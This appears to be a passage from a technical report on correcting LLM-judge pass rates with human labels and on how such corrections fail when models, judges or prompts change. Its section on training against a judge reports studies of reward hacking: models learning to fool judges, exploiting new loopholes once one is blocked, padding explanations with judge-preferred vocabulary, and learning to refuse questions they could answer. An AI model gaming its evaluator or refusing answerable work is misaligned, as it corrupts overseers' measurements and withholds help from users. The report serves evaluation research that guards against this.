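The forecast tests also work with response sets. Let Y be the share of graders who consider "toxic" a reasonable rating, and let f be the judge's estimate of that share. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the two by mean squared error, so the best f is again the conditional average of Y. The tests for unbiasedness and efficiency therefore apply unchanged. This last step is derived here rather than taken from their paper.

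### Graders who cannot assess the answers

A grader without the right expertise may not know whether a proof is valid or a medical answer is safe. In the extreme case, the grader approves good and bad answers equally often, so the grader's Youden's J is zero. The correction in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* then fails because its two equations no longer have a unique solution. Collecting more labels from such graders doesn't help. If they approve whatever is well written, a correction based on their labels will make the judge approve it too.

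One remedy is to have experts regrade a random sample of the answers. The evaluator can then apply PPI with the graders in place of the judge and the experts in place of the graders. If graders approve 60 per cent of all answers, and experts approve 8 percentage points fewer than graders on the sample, the corrected rate is 52 per cent. The experts should not see the earlier verdicts, which might influence them. To save money, evaluators often send experts only the answers on which the judge and the graders disagree, but the experts then never see the mistakes that both make, such as passing a bad answer because it sounds confident. A random sample can include those mistakes.

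Another remedy is to use tasks whose answers someone can check without a grader's opinion, such as computer code with reliable tests or documents with a planted error. The evaluator can measure the judge's errors directly on these tasks, and can also measure the graders' errors by mixing the answers, unmarked, with the ordinary ones. If graders approve 95 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the flawed ones, their J is 0.65, and the evaluator can use those rates to correct their other labels. This assumes that graders make mistakes equally often on both kinds of task, but they may do worse where nobody can check the answer.

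When no label is fully reliable, an evaluator can still combine several imperfect ones if their errors meet the independence condition described earlier. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* discusses how to make that condition more plausible by choosing which features to record, using models from different families, and varying their prompts. For example, recording tone can help if a confident tone misleads both people and AI judges.

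## When a correction fails on new models or under new conditions

Even perfect human labels describe only the answers that people graded. An evaluator who reuses a correction assumes that the judge errs on new answers in the same way as on the labelled ones. This assumption can fail if the new answers differ from the labelled ones or if the judge itself has changed.

### A new model with more persuasive mistakes

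Suppose the labelled sample for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 comes from a model that is right half of the time. In this constructed example, a new model is also right half of the time, but its mistakes are more persuasive. On the new model's answers, the judge's specificity falls to 0.5 and its sensitivity stays at 0.9, so it passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 per cent of them. The old corrections then give:

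| Method | Old model | New model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% | none |
| No correction | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| PPI with the old labels | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Old regression line | 50% | 56.3% | 6.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old rates | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |

If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, it would have passed 60 per cent of the new model's answers and the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have been exactly right. With the lower specificity, the estimate is 16.7 points too high, which is still closer to the truth than the raw pass rate, which is 20 points too high. But an evaluator usually wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one, and the correction makes that comparison less accurate by increasing the false gain from 10 points to 16.7.

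Rogan–Gladen enlarged the change in the pass rate because it divides every such change by J, here 0.6. A judge with constant error rates multiplies true differences by J, so dividing by J restores them. But in this case the whole change came from the judge, so there was no true difference to restore. Fiedler shows that any method that reuses old labels must divide by J to measure differences correctly when the judge's error rates are constant. When PPI++ is adapted for this purpose, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

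Fiedler also derives the size of the error. If θ is the new model's true pass rate, the old correction overestimates it by

(θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity) / old J

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.167, or 16.7 points. If the old J had been 0.2, the same fall in specificity would have produced an error of 50 points.

### What the difference in J can miss

Fiedler recommends that evaluators check whether J is high enough for each model and whether it differs between the models before they trust a corrected comparison. The second check uses a confidence interval for the difference in J. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator should not apply the same correction to both models.

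Fiedler simulated two models whose true pass rates differed by 5 points, with a judge whose sensitivity equalled its specificity. When J differed by only 0.05 between the models, the 95 per cent intervals from a shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and even less often as J fell. In another set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest gap, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the truth than the raw scores did. PPI++ with separate labels for each model had coverage close to 95 per cent throughout.

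However, the difference in J may not reveal a serious problem. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient towards the new model, and its sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 1.0 while its specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. J is still 0.6, but the judge again passes 70 per cent of the answers and the old correction again gives 66.7 per cent. If both rates instead fell by 0.1, J would drop to 0.4, yet the judge would pass 60 per cent and the old correction would be exactly right. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both, with confidence intervals.

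### Wrong answers from real judges

Fiedler then compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample, and the rest as the test. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers, to imitate an evaluator who has labels only for an existing model.

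In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of that difference were:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.2 | +13.3 |

The raw scores favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction favoured it by a much larger margin. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected difference had a 95 per cent interval of −49.3 to −19.4 points, so the result looked conclusive. The error came from a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large passed 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma 3's. The shared correction counted the extra failures as wrong answers and put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24 per cent, when the true figure was 77.

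Fiedler's checks would have flagged the problem, since Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Separate labels did not make Rogan–Gladen usable either, because with J so low its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

With either judge, PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overstated the better model's lead by about 9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers. The overestimates were nearly the same for both judges and came from the same labelled questions, so a likely explanation is that Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on those questions relative to Qwen.

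The engineering results show why the two error rates need separate checks. Gemma 3 was 1.2 points more accurate than Qwen in engineering, but the shared correction for Mistral Large put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points. The interval for the difference in J included zero, so that check did not clearly reveal the problem. The interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, because Mistral Large passed 36 per cent of Gemma 3's wrong answers and only 20 per cent of Qwen's.

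Even separate checks can miss an error that matters when two models perform similarly. In mathematics, the models differed by only 0.3 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, neither error rate differed significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels put the difference at −0.4 points, and its interval contained the true value. The checks also require some labels for each model, which reduces the appeal of sharing a correction.

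### Small changes to a product

A team that adjusts a chatbot's prompt or search system may be looking for an improvement of a point or two, and then even a small change in the judge's error rates can reverse the result. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example from work at Spotify on deciding which changes to release. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.85. The new version raises the true pass rate from 63 to 65 per cent, but the judge is 3 points less sensitive to its answers. The change in the judge's pass rate is then

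0.85 × 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.65 = −0.0025

A true gain of 2 points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. With 1,000 tasks per version, a true gain of 1.6 points would appear as a loss 58 per cent of the time.

Human labels for both versions remove the problem, but many are needed. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.87 with 80 per cent probability, the team would need about 1,800 good answers from each version. If the team can establish only that neither error rate moved by more than 3 points, the true change could be anywhere between −3.8 and +3.2 points by Schultzberg's formula, and the judge's scores would give almost no information about whether the new version is better.

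### Forecast errors that stop being predictable

Economists have long seen corrections work on past data and fail afterwards. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested whether correcting for known biases could have improved American forecasts at the time. For each quarter, they estimated a bias from the errors known by then, corrected the next forecast, and compared the squared errors of the corrected and original forecasts.

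Most corrections made the forecasts worse. Adjusting for the past mean error raised the squared error for 11 of 12 economic variables, including a 42 per cent increase for one measure of inflation. The Mincer–Zarnowitz correction raised it for 9 of the 12. Interest rates were the main exception. For several decades, forecasters kept underestimating how far rates would fall, so correcting for their mean error reduced the squared error for all eight rates, by between 6 and 40 per cent.

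Basing the correction on only the latest ten years helped little. A shorter period lets the correction adapt faster when a bias changes, but it makes the estimates noisier, and the noise outweighed the benefit. Eva and Winkler acknowledge that their test can miss a stable bias more easily than a test on the full sample, but they still think unstable biases are the more likely explanation for most of the failures.

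An evaluator with labels for several generations of models could run the same test on a judge by fitting a correction to the older models, applying it to the newer ones and comparing the corrected scores with the raw scores. The experiments with CaLLM held out prompts, which guards against overfitting but does not test whether a correction works on a new model.

### Testing whether the errors have changed

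A test over all the data can also miss a bias that changes direction. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that professional and Federal Reserve forecasts of US inflation were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades. Such errors partly cancel out in a long sample. Rossi therefore recommends measuring performance over shorter periods as well as on average.

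When the evaluator knows when the change may have happened, such as the arrival of a new model, the simplest test adds terms for the change to a regression. For a pass/fail judge, the regression of the judge's verdict on the human label is convenient because its coefficients are the error rates:

f = r + J × Y + new × (d₀ + d₁ Y) + u

Here r is the share of the old model's bad answers that the judge passed, and "new" is 1 for the new model's answers and 0 otherwise. The coefficient d₀ is the change in that share, and d₀ + d₁ is the change in sensitivity. In the example with persuasive mistakes, d₀ is 0.2 and d₁ is −0.2. A joint test of whether both are zero checks the assumption behind reusing Rogan–Gladen, which is that the judge's error rates haven't changed. To check whether an old regression line still holds, the evaluator would instead put the human label on the left and the judge's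 score on the right, because that correction assumes that the average human label for a given score stays constant.

If nobody knows when a change occurred, the evaluator can run the regression on successive periods and use the largest test statistic. This requires a higher critical value than a single test, because the largest of many statistics will often be high by chance. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, developed tests of unbiasedness and efficiency for unstable conditions. Their tests provided more evidence against the rationality of Federal Reserve and private forecasts than earlier tests had.

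Whether a test finds a change in a regression's intercept or slope can depend on whether it lets them change at different times. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) regressed the errors of 24 inflation forecasters on their forecast revisions. Over the full period, 14 of the 24 forecasters looked rational. A method that let the intercept and slope change at different times found a change in every regression, including those 14. The more common Bai–Perron test, which requires both to change at the same time, found changes in only 13 of the 24.

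Rossi also warns that a change in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in how well it forecasts. Similarly, in the earlier case, sensitivity and specificity both fell by 0.1 but the old correction stayed right. An evaluator should therefore also test the corrected result directly by comparing it with the average of fresh human labels.

### A new judge version, prompt or set of examples

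The judge can change while the answers stay the same. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) changed only the four graded examples in the prompt of a judge, Llama 3.1 8B. It graded the same 200 answers to questions about videos each time. Two people also graded the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. By this standard, 56.5 per cent of the answers were accepted.

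The judge accepted 55 to 58 per cent when its examples were balanced or had one acceptance and three rejections, and 86 per cent when they had three acceptances and one rejection. On a second dataset, the same set of three acceptances and one rejection raised the judge's acceptance rate to 19.5 points above the human rate. The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set had mostly acceptances, and it also contained a different mix of questions. In a separate comparison with one example instead of four, scores were also higher when the example was an acceptance.

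According to the published error counts, the judge's sensitivity was 0.63 and its specificity 0.54 with one of the balanced sets. With mostly accepted examples, they were 0.94 and 0.24. J was almost the same, at 0.17 and 0.18. But reusing the balanced set's rates to correct the 86 per cent with the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a pass rate of 238 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues did not make this calculation, and a J so low would be a reason to distrust the correction anyway.

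A change of judge does not require new human labels. As Fiedler points out, the evaluator can run the new judge on the answers that people have already graded and estimate the correction again. To do this, the evaluator needs to keep the full text of those answers and the exact prompt, and record the judge's version. The evaluator also needs to rerun the judge on those answers from time to time, because a company may update a model without changing its name.

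The old labels lose much of their value if someone has used them to improve the prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 directories of code until the judge agreed exactly with human labels 80 per cent of the time. With the same prompt, exact agreement was only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Training a model against a corrected judge

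When a developer uses a judge's scores as rewards, training changes the answers the judge scores. Rossi mentions a similar problem in finance, where a pattern in prices may disappear because investors try to profit from it. A judge's errors are more likely to grow than to disappear, since training rewards any answer that the judge overrates.

In a constructed example, 1 per cent of a model's answers are of a kind that the judge always passes and people always reject. These answers change the average judge error by only −0.01, and a labelled sample of 200 would contain about two of them. If training raises their share to 40 per cent, they change the average by −0.40. The original correction was accurate for the labelled answers, but hardly any of those were of this kind.

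In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used labelled answers from before the training to correct each judge's scores with a logistic curve. Wang then used the corrected scores to train two small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics. The judge saw each question and solution but not the correct answer.

During training of the smaller model, a judge based on Qwen 2.5 3B went from passing 27 per cent of wrong answers to passing 86 per cent. On separate test questions, the judge accepted 57 per cent of that model's answers before training and 91 per cent after 150 steps, while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. In one typical failure with a stronger judge, the larger model set out every step of a solution correctly but got the final sum wrong.

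None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised average test accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. When Wang instead rewarded the larger model for correct answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge explains at least part of the lack of progress. The smaller model showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were usually fooled less, but even the strongest ended up passing about half of the wrong answers. All the models were small and old by current standards, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly a model would learn to fool a frontier judge.

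Rogan–Gladen with the original error rates would have failed badly here. Wang set the pass threshold so that the judge's sensitivity was 0.80 at the start, which makes J about 0.53. Suppose the trained model is right 25 per cent of the time and the judge's sensitivity has not changed. The judge would then pass about 84 per cent of the answers, and the old correction would give an estimated accuracy of 108 per cent.

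Correcting one known error in a judge isn't enough, because a model in training can learn to exploit another. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a rule to block one error in each of four training runs. In every run the model exploited another error instead, and in three of the four the researchers had named that error in their advance predictions. An automatic search for better prompts can also exploit a judge's errors, without any training. In one system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the search learned to fill explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the score without improving the content.

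A judge that wrongly rejects good answers can also harm the model it trains. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a model can learn to refuse questions it could answer correctly if the judge consistently rejected answers of that kind. Using several judges did not help when they made the same error. An evaluator who audits only the answers the judge passed would miss these rejections.

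### What to monitor and when to relabel

What an evaluator should do depends on what has changed:

| Change | Response | New human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version, prompt or examples | Run the new judge on the stored labelled answers | Only if someone tuned the prompt on them |
| New model | Label a random sample of its answers | Yes |
| New grading instructions | Regrade a sample under the new instructions | Yes |
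| Training against the judge | Label random answers at regular intervals | Yes, repeatedly |

Large failures can be found with few labels. In the example with persuasive mistakes, the old correction gives 66.7 per cent when the truth is 50 per cent. About 70 random labels from the new model would reveal that gap with 80 per cent probability. Small failures are much harder to find, as the 1,800 good answers per version in Schultzberg's example illustrate.

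The sample must include answers on which the judge seems reliable. Schultzberg shows that if a team releases changes based on the judge's scores alone and runs experiments on users only in doubtful cases, it can't detect that high scores have stopped predicting real improvements. The team can fix this by also running experiments on a random share of the changes it would otherwise have released untested. Human grading has the same weakness if people see only the answers the judge was unsure about.

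Statistics that need no human labels can't replace these checks. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a standard measure of internal consistency for Claude Haiku 4.5 as it checked short answers against lists of ten points. The measure was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Comparison with human labels, however, showed that the judge credited answers with 10.4 per cent of the points they lacked but missed only 0.1 per cent of those they contained.

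A sudden change in the judge's pass rate is still a useful reason to collect labels early, although a better model and a more lenient judge can produce the same change. A corrected rate below zero or above 100 per cent is another reason. During training, the clearest warning is a judge score that keeps rising while human approval does not.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, an evaluator who tests once a month at the 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold, such as 0.4 per cent, lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, but the evaluator then needs more labels to detect a real change.

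Until new labels arrive, the evaluator can report how wrong the old correction might be. If sensitivity and specificity may each have moved by up to 0.05, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for the new model could be off by as much as 0.05/J. With a J of 0.6, that is 8.3 percentage points, so an apparent gain of 5 points could be entirely due to a change in the judge's error rates.
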